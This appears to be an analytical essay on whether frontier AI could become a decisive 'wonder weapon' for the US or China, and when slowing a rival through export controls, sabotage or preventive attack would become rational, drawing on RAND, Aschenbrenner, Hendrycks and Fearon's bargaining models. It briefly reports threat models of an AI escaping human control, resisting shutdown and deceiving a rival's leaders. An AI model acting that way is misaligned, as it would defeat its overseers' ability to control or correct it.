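# Frontier AI as a Decisive "Wonder Weapon", and When Slowing Rivals Would Become a Great-Power Aim

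## What "wonder weapon" means, and what slowing a rival would involve

In the debate over artificial intelligence and international security, a "wonder weapon" is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Some strategists think that advanced AI could be such a weapon, or could produce one. If they are right, or if political leaders believe them, a great power would have strong reason to keep its rivals from getting it first, and slowing another country's AI research could become one of the main aims of its foreign policy. The United States and China are the usual example, but either side in any rivalry could reason the same way, whether it is ahead or behind.

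Jim Mitre (2025), a vice president of the American policy research organisation RAND, presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on 25 March 2025. He asked what the government would do if, within a few years, a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million computer programmers on demand, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. His immediate worry was the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, since a workforce that could repair a country's own software could also search a rival's for flaws.

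Mitre did not claim to know the answer. In the recorded version of the testimony, he urged the government to learn what the technology can do, look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and plan for surprises, including one in which China pulls ahead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises RAND has since run, in which people playing senior US officials face crises of this sort under a simulated National Security Advisor.

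### Frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

Three terms for advanced AI recur in the debate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold of AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable". A government that cannot tell when its rival has crossed that threshold may have to act on suspicion.

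A definition can also include much of what an argument is meant to prove. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, do not share a definition of AGI. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, requires that AGI be able to improve itself without human help. This brings in the idea of an intelligence explosion, rapid and self-reinforcing progress in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Anyone who defines AGI this way has already granted a good part of the case for a sudden and overwhelming lead, much more than someone who means only "as good as a person at most desk work".

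James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the collection, doubts that superintelligence can be usefully defined. He calls the phrase "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder. He prefers to ask what such a system could not do, because a government cannot plan sensibly if the debate allows AI any power consistent with physics.

A wonder weapon might not require AGI. Mitre's million programmers only need to be good at programming, and a model could fill that role while remaining poor at many other things.

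### The five problems

Mitre based his testimony on a paper he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd published in February 2025. They sorted the dangers that AGI poses to national security into five problems, the first of which is the wonder weapon. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that the enemy can no longer retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave that June to a US defence research programme, mentions another possible form, tools that could accurately predict how complex situations will turn out. Mitre said in the talk that no such tools existed at the time.

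The next problem on the list is a systemic shift in power, which is broader than a single weapon. AGI might change what makes a military strong: whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions or delegate them. Being first may give little advantage here. Mitre points to the history of military innovation, in which the ability to adopt a new technology has generally mattered more than making the initial breakthrough.

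The third problem is that nonexperts could gain the means to build weapons of mass destruction. An AI system could act as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context, although Mitre adds that knowing how to build such a weapon is still some way from building it. The fourth problem is artificial entities with agency of their own. An AI might operate beyond human control, pursue ends its designers never intended, and resist being switched off.

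Last is instability. Governments and companies racing for AGI might bring on the conflict that they hoped their lead would deter.

Of these problems, only wonder weapons and systemic shifts give a government a motive to hold another country back, because they alter relative power, so that one state's gain is its rival's loss. A terrorist with an engineered virus, or an AI that nobody can switch off, endangers both the United States and China. Fearon thinks the two countries might therefore cooperate against terrorists' use of AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

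Instability, by contrast, comes from how states react to what they think the technology will do. Mueller argues that the risk of an attack depends less on the real pace of progress towards AGI, and the real consequences of reaching it, than on what leaders believe about them. In the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb drove many of the scientists who built the American one, but Germany decided during the war against an all-out effort and never built a bomb.

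These fears reflect what international relations scholars call a commitment problem. A state that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may prefer to act before that happens. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* formally models a version of this problem. It starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both cooperated. In the model, cooperation between the United States and China yields the highest economic growth, but the two end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike intensifies the rivalry further. The results depend on the designer's choice of payoffs, so they are better evidence of how a wonder weapon could contribute to instability than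 of what either government will do.

Mitre also warned, in the talk that SMA summarises, that progress on one of the five problems may undermine work on another. Slowing a rival is a fair example, because a government that does it to forestall a wonder weapon might make war more likely.

### A lead, a first-mover advantage and a decisive advantage

The history of the term "wonder weapon" makes it awkward to use seriously. As the war turned against Germany from 1942, Nazi propaganda promised the public *Wunderwaffen*, revolutionary weapons that would reverse Germany's losses. Most never got beyond the prototype, and others came too late or in numbers too small to matter. In German today, the word is mostly ironic and means a miracle cure that will not work.

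The V-2 rocket is the most instructive of the *Wunderwaffen* because it worked. It was the first long-range guided ballistic missile, with a range of about 320 kilometres and a top speed above 5,000 kilometres an hour, and the Allies could not shoot it down in flight. Germany built roughly 6,000 and fired many at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945. But each carried only about a tonne of conventional explosive and was too inaccurate to reliably hit a target smaller than a large city. The rockets killed thousands of people but did not stop the Allied armies.

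Germany had a technical lead over every other country in rocketry. People who say a country is "winning" in AI often mean only that it has this kind of lead, because its best model scores higher or its companies own more chips.

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of getting a capability before others, and it can be large, small or brief. Fearon cites Azerbaijan, whose early and skilful use of drones helped it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. This advantage settled who held one disputed territory but did not make Azerbaijan the dominant power in its region.

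The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough to bring "complete world domination" within reach. Mateusz, who quotes the definition in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that people who urge the United States to race for AGI tend to use other terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats all three terms as the same idea. That seems hasty in Amodei's case, because a country can be robustly superior to its rivals and still have to bargain with them.

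Mateusz emphasizes that superiority can fall far short of dominance. He observes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three. But American forces overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks in 2003. The casualties and expense of ruling a country whose people resisted defeated the United States in the years that followed. A state might use a decisive advantage for something less ambitious, such as disarming a rival and then leaving it alone. The wars are still a reasonable warning if the term is used in its full sense, in which the winner imposes its will with losses it can accept.

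A nuclear power presents a harder obstacle if it has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States protect this ability by putting missiles on submarines or moving trucks, so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all at once. A country with such a force could lose every conventional battle and still be able to destroy the winner's cities. An attack that took this ability away would be a "splendid first strike", an old term in nuclear strategy in which "splendid" means only that the attack succeeds completely and the other side cannot retaliate.

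Mitre borrowed the phrase for his "splendid first cyber strike", an attack through computer networks that would disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. As he described it, the attack would not sink a submarine. Whether AI could progress from such a cyberattack to sinking submarines is one of the main disputes between those who think it could be decisive and those who do not.

### Running faster, or slowing the other side

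A government that fears a rival's wonder weapon can speed up its own work or slow the rival's, and writers often recommend doing both. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes proposals ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military preemption to stop anyone from building AGI. It leans towards neither and urges humility about whether AGI is possible at all (CNAS 2025). Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* combines the two approaches. Its "protect" heading covers export controls and deterrence, "promote" covers faster adoption of AI by the American military, and a third heading, "prepare", includes diplomacy with China.

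Both approaches widen a leader's margin. Running faster leaves the rival free to follow, and perhaps to copy, while slowing the rival takes something away from it, which gives it a grievance and a reason to retaliate. The country behind has the same choice, though it may not want to stop the leader at all. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI, steal what it can of their research, and then put the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would undermine that plan by destroying research that China hoped to copy.

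The choice also changes over time. CNAS (2026) divides a race between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is close to reaching it, only one has it, and both have it. The phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

A state that does decide to slow a rival has five broad means:

- It can withhold inputs, above all compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that AI companies need to train and run their models), by means of export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or related technology abroad.
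- It can protect secrets, both by keeping spies away from its companies' models and research and by obstructing distillation, in which a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a leader's and so copies some of its capability.
- It can sabotage the rival's work, for instance by corrupting software or damaging equipment, and the threat of this is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which each state expects rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.
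- It can use force against data centres, chip factories and power stations, or against the people who do the research.
- It can negotiate mutual limits, which slow both sides and need some way for each to check on the other.

A preventive attack is force, sabotage or cyberattack that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack answers an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive". The difference matters because a state that strikes preventively is attacking a country that may have had no plan to attack it.

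These means can also be combined. Miles Brundage, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, suggests giving countries access to the next generation of chips only if they meet safety and security standards that inspectors can verify. A country that broke the rules could lose its supply, or the seller could switch off its chips remotely. In extreme cases, a coalition of compliant states might threaten military action. Brundage distinguishes such a threat from a preemptive strike because it refers to well-defined standards that the target has violated.

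## The case that frontier AI could be decisive

Sabotage and military force are drastic measures against a rival, and even export controls lose the seller money and goodwill. A government would hardly use them over a technology in which it could tolerate coming second. The argument that second place would be intolerable is mostly about speed. If AI systems took over the work of AI research, research would accelerate, and a country that was a few months ahead at that point would end up years ahead in technology. It would then use that lead to gain power before anyone else could catch up.

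Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the fullest version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He wants the United States and its allies to win the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accepts much of his reasoning but argues that a bid for outright dominance would provoke rivals into sabotaging it. The belief that frontier AI could be decisive is still current. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns of an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

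### From automated research to faster progress

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that AI has to do only one job to set off an intelligence explosion, that of an AI researcher. The job consists of reading papers, thinking of experiments, programming them, interpreting the results and starting again. All of this happens on a computer, so clumsy robots and slow laboratory work would not hold it back. In 2024 he thought AI could match the best human researchers at this by the end of 2027.

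He then estimates how many automated researchers the world's chips could run. He expected the world to have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027. At 2024 prices, these would generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, that output matches the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting half the chips aside for experiments leaves about 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers that a leading AI company had.

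Aschenbrenner claims that a million times more researchers would speed up progress only about tenfold. He estimates that better algorithms had been roughly tripling the AI capability a company could get from a given chip each year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. He thinks automated researchers could make that decade of progress in a year or less. The gain would be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. Hendrycks and colleagues also suppose only a tenfold speedup, from 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each working at 100 times human pace.

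*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, reaches the same conclusion by extrapolating a trend. According to Forethought, the cognitive labour that AI models supply is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even if improvement slowed to half its current rate, AI could come to contribute more to technological progress than all human researchers, and its labour could then grow another millionfold within a decade.

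Labour is only one input, though. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and automated researchers would have no more chips than the people they replaced. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck and credits James Bradbury with the best statement of it. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, while perhaps a thousand people work on frontier algorithms at the leading companies, yet the companies make most of the progress. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics lack chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics did not work on large language models until recently, and that those who do lack the know-how the companies have accumulated.

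He also thinks automated researchers could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips by checking their code exhaustively, testing ideas at small scale, and learning to predict results without running the experiment. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding errors and low-value experiments would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. This evidence is informal, and only the top of that range gives the full speed-up he needs.

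Incomplete automation would also limit how much AI could speed up research. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research could go at most ten times faster. If it did 70 percent, the maximum would be a little over three times. Aschenbrenner accepts the principle and offers a slower schedule to allow for it, in which AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026–27, by 3 or more in 2027–28, and by 10 or more in 2028–29.

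Ideas may also get harder to find. He estimates that algorithms improved a hundredfold over four years while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, and he infers that progress would sustain itself once AI supplied the researchers. But he credits the staff with gains that also depended on a huge growth in computing power. His more modest fallback is that a millionfold increase in research effort should bring one very large jump, even if the process fizzles out afterwards.

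### What a six-month lead contains

Suppose two countries are six months apart in AI research. The leader automates its research today, which makes its progress ten times faster. The follower automates its own research six months from now. By then the leader has made another five years' worth of progress at the old rate. If automation only doubles the pace, the leader has made one year's worth.

The same multiplication gives the size of the gap, in years of progress at the old rate, for other leads and other speed-ups:

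| Research speed-up | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 2 times | 6 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 3 times | 9 months | 18 months | 6 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 5 years | 20 years |

If the follower also starts working ten times faster, the gap stays at five years' worth of progress. For the gap to keep widening, the speed-up must itself grow as the AI improves. People who think AI will be decisive generally expect this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls their view the "dominance doctrine". It says they believe the best available AI systems would eventually set the pace of research, so any gap could only grow. Anthropic once predicted something similar for business, telling investors in a pitch deck quoted in the paper that the companies with the best models of 2025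 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch.

The gap could also close if research slows because ideas or chips run short, or if the follower steals the leader's model, which would let it catch up at once. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could convey the essential algorithms in an hour-long call, and that China could steal the automated researcher itself and start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, partly so that it could use some of that time for safety work without falling behind.

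The years in the table are years of AI research. A country that gains five years has much better AI, but it still has to use that AI to find submarines or build missiles.

### Offensive military and cyber power

Karl Mueller, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, describes four kinds of capability that AGI's advocates expect it to give a state: attacks that no other state could defend against, defences that would make the country invulnerable even to a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. He calls them hypothetical. They differ considerably in what the AI would have to do and how long the leading state would have to stay ahead.

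In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a historical model for a decisive technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was dug in and matched or outnumbered the American-led coalition. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, stealth and sensors. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

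The numbers are roughly consistent. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the old pace. At that pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years. For a one-year lead to be worth that much progress, the pace would have to be at least twenty times the old one.

But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before its ground forces advanced. A country whose AI has just designed a better missile still has to test it, manufacture it and teach soldiers to use it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The war is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a conventional battle, provided the technology is already deployed.

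Aschenbrenner also makes the bolder claim that a lead of "mere months" could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. The leading country would have little time to manufacture anything, so it would have to win with what its first superintelligent systems could do almost immediately. His examples are hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons.

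The hacking would be very difficult because the AI would need to get into many separate military networks, including some with no internet connection, stay there unnoticed, and disable them all at about the same time. It would have to finish before the rival's engineers or AI found and fixed the flaws it was exploiting. Current models' performance against defended networks is therefore directly relevant to the claim.

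Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage here. Operators of power grids and waterworks often leave software flaws unfixed for years, because they cannot shut their systems down for repairs or because the supplier has gone out of business. An attacker can break in through any one of these flaws, so a defender has to fix them all. But to disarm a country, an attacker has to reach every missile unit, because any it misses can still fire.

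They distinguish two levels of success. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents remained intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly", which is much harder to imagine, would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, takes a more sceptical view in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper connects many of the proposed wonder weapons with the speed at which an AGI could act. It grants that an AGI might find the easiest way through prepared defences, but adds that even this would be far from easy.

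### Defence against nuclear attack

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably defeat even a secure second strike, without heavy casualties for the attacker. His account combines attack and defence, and has three parts:

- Better sensors, and better analysis of what they pick up, find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers.
- Millions or billions of drones the size of a mouse slip into the rival's territory, locate its nuclear forces and sabotage them.
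- Missile defences stop whatever the rival still manages to launch, with robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

He adds that a superintelligence might discover something wholly new, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

His example of missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles. More than half of these were drones, which fly far more slowly than ballistic missiles, and none carried a nuclear warhead. Even a 99 percent success rate would let three of 300 warheads through, enough to destroy three cities. If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the 300 before launch, the same defence would face only 30 and would probably stop them all. The leader would therefore need both the first strike and the defence, and would have to trust them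 without ever having tried them together against a real opponent.

In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) consider how faster research might expose submarines. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing would be fifty years ahead of where it was otherwise expected to be at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues use the example to convey the scale of the planning problem, without predicting when or whether this will happen. Faster research would also find a way to see through the ocean only if physics allows one.

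The leading state would also have to move from discovery to a working system before its rival noticed. A navy that suspected its submarines were visible could change how it operated them, or its government could put more warheads on other delivery vehicles. Fearon replies that no state could be confident of disarming a well-protected nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner does not recommend the attack. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. But until then he expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", because a country falling behind would have limited time to disable the leader's data centres.

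### Economic growth

The economic route to dominance is slower and needs no single weapon. Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate office work and then to solve robotics, which he considers mainly a software problem. Robots would then build factories that make more robots. A country that keeps adding machines now runs short of people to operate them, and robots would remove this limit. He thinks the economy could grow 30 percent a year, and perhaps double several times a year.

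That would be extraordinary, though growth has sped up before. Aschenbrenner cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled about every 860 years when farming dominated, every 58 years after science and commerce took over in the eighteenth century, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

A short lead gives less of an advantage in economic growth than in the Gulf War comparison. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years and could probably outproduce its rival in every kind of weapon. After two years it will be only 1.6 times as large, and the ratio will stay there if the follower also begins to grow at 30 percent. The American economy is larger than China's by roughly that ratio today, at market exchange rates, and this does not let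 the United States dictate to China.

So the leader would need either a lead of many years or growth far above 30 percent. If its economy doubled every six months, a two-year head start would make it about fifteen times as large as its rival. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation and public resistance would slow growth in much of the economy. He expects countries to remove these obstacles first where competition forces them to, as in military production, so economic growth could still lead to a military advantage. A country with enough robot factories could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

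Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this route depends mainly on chips. A chip that runs a capable AI agent does the work of an employee, so a country could in effect buy labour by buying chips. Its power would then depend less on its population than on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it. A rival could fall behind simply by owning fewer chips, so a government has a reason to restrict chip sales even if it does not believe in superweapons.

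Economic change has a better record of shifting power than any single weapon. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea. Its makers designed it for merchant ships, but it also let European navies reach nations that had been safe from them.

### Information control in rival societies

People who think AI could be decisive give Mueller's last category the least attention. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligent systems could hack television and election systems and "cunningly persuade generals and electorates". He presents this as a way to overthrow the American government, so the danger applies to the country that builds the AI as much as to its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "fog of war machine" that would produce elaborate deceptions to confuse an enemy.

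Both works compare a country that has superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors. Aschenbrenner notes that Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards conquered an Aztec empire of several million people, and he credits their cunning in strategy and diplomacy as well as their technology. Cortés won tens of thousands of indigenous allies by exploiting hatred of Aztec rule, which supports the point about diplomacy. But smallpox also killed a large part of the Aztec population, so the conquest is a poor measure of what cunning and better weapons can do.

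To disarm a nuclear power this way, an AI would have to persuade or deceive the people who control that country's nuclear weapons before they learned to distrust what they saw and heard, and keep them persuaded through a crisis. If it did, the leading state would not need to find the rival's submarines, because the rival's government would choose not to retaliate. Aschenbrenner says much less about how this would work than about sensors and drones, as do Hendrycks and colleagues.

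### The premises

Amadori and colleagues break the dominance doctrine into three claims: automated research can produce an insurmountable lead in AI, the leader can turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, and it can use this advantage to neutralise its opponents. Each contains further assumptions. For a first arrival to be decisive by the military route, all of the following must hold:

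1. Companies or governments can build AI that does most or all of AI research. Adherents of the doctrine expect superintelligence within a few years, some of them between 2026 and 2029.
2. Automated research is several times faster than human research, despite the shortage of chips for experiments and any work that people still have to do.
3. The lead lasts. The rival does not steal the model, copy it or make the same discoveries in time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, includes in the strong version of the argument the assumption that the leader can hold its lead indefinitely.
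4. The leader turns better AI into usable power while it is still ahead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list this among the separate challenges that an American national AI project would face, and treat how to do it as an open research question.
5. The resulting power overcomes nuclear retaliation, or so frightens the rival that it gives in.
6. The rival does not use force or sabotage first.
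7. The people who run the AI keep control of it.
8. The leading country stays politically intact. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI seizes power at home.

People who agree on many of the other premises disagree about the seventh. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents largely share the same expectations about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but think its makers will lose control of it. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold this view and want an international halt. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely" if a state pursues automated research as fast as it can. To anyone who expects loss of control, both their own state's project and a rival's are dangerous, even if the rival has no hostile plans.

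The economic route does not require the fifth premise, at least at first, because a country can outgrow its rival without attacking it. But it depends more on the third premise. Unless growth is far faster than 30 percent a year, the leader has to stay ahead for most of a decade, which gives the rival much longer to copy the technology, steal it or interfere.

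## When slowing a rival would be worth the cost

Even if frontier AI could be decisive, a government would need a reason to slow its rival instead of making a deal. Sabotage and war are expensive for both sides. Two countries that feared each other's AI could avoid that expense by agreeing to share the technology or to leave each other alone.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states ever fail to make such deals. Suppose two countries have an even chance of winning a territory worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each then expects to gain 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 30. Fearon finds two main reasons why sensible leaders might fight anyway. They may misjudge each other, because states bluff about their resolve and hide what their forces can do. They may also be unable to trust each other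 to keep a deal, even if they understand each other perfectly. This commitment problem can be severe when one side is about to become much stronger.

### Why a promise of restraint fails

In Fearon's model, a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, share a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. A will be stronger from the second period onwards, so B's best chance in a war is now. B does better to attack at once if:

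δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war now, and p₂ is its higher chance from the next period onwards. B's cost of fighting is c_B. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value both states place today on a benefit of 1 that arrives one period later. Roughly, the left side is the growth in A's power, and the right side is B's cost of war, scaled down because B bears it once while the benefits recur.

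As an invented example, suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10 today. Suppose also that war reduces B's payoff by 2 and that A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The left side is then 0.14 and the right side 0.02, so B attacks. If B fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning 10, so it expects 4 after subtracting its losses from the war. Once A is stronger, B will expect only 2 from a war, so A can take 0.8 of the benefits in every later period without B attacking. Even if A gave B everything in the first period, B would get only 2.8 by waiting, which is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now.

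Both states would be better off with an equal split forever, worth 5 to each, and A has good reason to offer one while it is weak. But once A is stronger, it can demand a share of 0.8, and B will still prefer accepting to fighting. No court or police force can hold A to the earlier terms. B knows this in advance, so A's promise doesn't prevent the attack.

Learning that A is peaceful would not stop B from attacking either, because B already knows that A would like to avoid a war and does not expect A to attack later. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much more of the world's oil could have driven a harder bargain with every country that bought it.

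Before the First World War, Austria-Hungary and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian state. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing, because once Russia grew stronger, it could have pushed a little harder and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way.

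Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits has the same problem. China would have to rely on the promise just as it was losing the power to enforce it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this problem contributes to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

Fearon does mention a remedy: the rising state could give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once did this and called it "compensation". A state that gained territory sometimes let the others make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. The AI equivalent would be giving the rival chips or a copy of the best model. Karl Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues lists deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack as another possible reassurance. Any of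 these measures would take away much of the advantage the leader was racing for, so a government that wants dominance would probably refuse.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

The right side of Fearon's inequality shrinks almost to nothing if the states are very patient, because the losses from a single war are small compared with an endless stream of benefits. This makes war look too easy to justify. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) avoids this problem by assuming that war destroys a fixed share of everything in dispute. If Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and k is the share that war destroys, patient states fight when Δ(1 − k) > k.

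In Powell's more general version of the rule, peace breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. The surplus exists because fighting is wasteful, so the more destructive a war would be, the larger the surplus.

If war destroyed a fifth of what was in dispute, B would attack only if A's chance of winning was about to rise by more than 0.25. If war destroyed half, the rise would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A full-scale nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of what the United States and China value. In this model, then, even a decisive gain in the rival's power would not make it rational to start such a war deliberately. But a limited attack, such as sabotaging a data centre, destroys very little by itself, and the danger is that it leads to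 something worse.

Speed matters because A can prevent war through concessions to B if power shifts gradually. In the example with invented numbers, A's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 in one period and B attacks. If the chance instead rose by 0.05 in each of four periods, A could keep the peace by giving B enough each time, beginning with 0.85 of the benefits. A rival that slowly became richer and better armed would leave time for such bargaining, but an intelligence explosion that delivered many years of progress in a few months might not.

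A weapon that favours whoever strikes first creates a related problem, which Fearon compares to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell shows that this is also a sudden shift in power, since a state that doesn't attack gives its rival the chance to strike first. Two countries would be in this position if each had a cyberattack that could disable the other's ability to retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, because the European powers of 1914 had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks these advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

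Powell describes another motive that does not require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer a war that could end the expense. President Dwight Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States went on paying for deterrence and did not attack. A government that had to outspend its rival on AI indefinitely might also consider war as a way to end the expense.

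### Declining powers and major wars

Preventive motives are common in the history of war. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin with a dominant military power that expects to decline. His leading example is Germany in 1914, which was strong but saw Russia growing faster.

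Wikisum's *Copeland*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes on the book, describes a declining state's options in Copeland's theory as ranging from reassuring its rival, through containing it or provoking a crisis, to starting a war. The deeper and more certain the decline, the more risk of an unintended war the state will accept. It also considers whether tough measures would halt the decline and how likely the rival is to attack once stronger. A state with a smaller economy and less potential than its rival is more inclined to gamble, since it has little hope of recovering peacefully.

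Copeland and Fearon interpret 1914 differently. Copeland thinks Germany provoked the crisis to start a war with Russia and make it look like Russia's fault. Fearon writes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and that fear of Russian growth made them much more willing to risk a war but did not cause it on its own. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who found that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. On either reading, a country that fears decline becomes more dangerous in a crisis that began over something else. Taiwan is the obvious candidate for such a crisis between the United States and China.

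Either the United States or China could be the declining power. If China seemed about to overtake the United States in AI, American leaders would see a long military lead disappearing. If American companies were about to automate AI research, Chinese leaders might see decades of economic and military gains lose their value within a year or two.

### A simple test, with illustrative numbers

The commitment problem explains why a government might want to slow its rival, but not how much it should pay to do so. For this, a simple calculation of expected value is useful:

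Gain from delay = cut in the chance that the rival arrives first × d × loss if arriving first is decisive

Here d is the chance that arriving first is decisive. The loss is set at 100, and all other losses are measured on the same scale. The numbers below are not estimates of the real risks.

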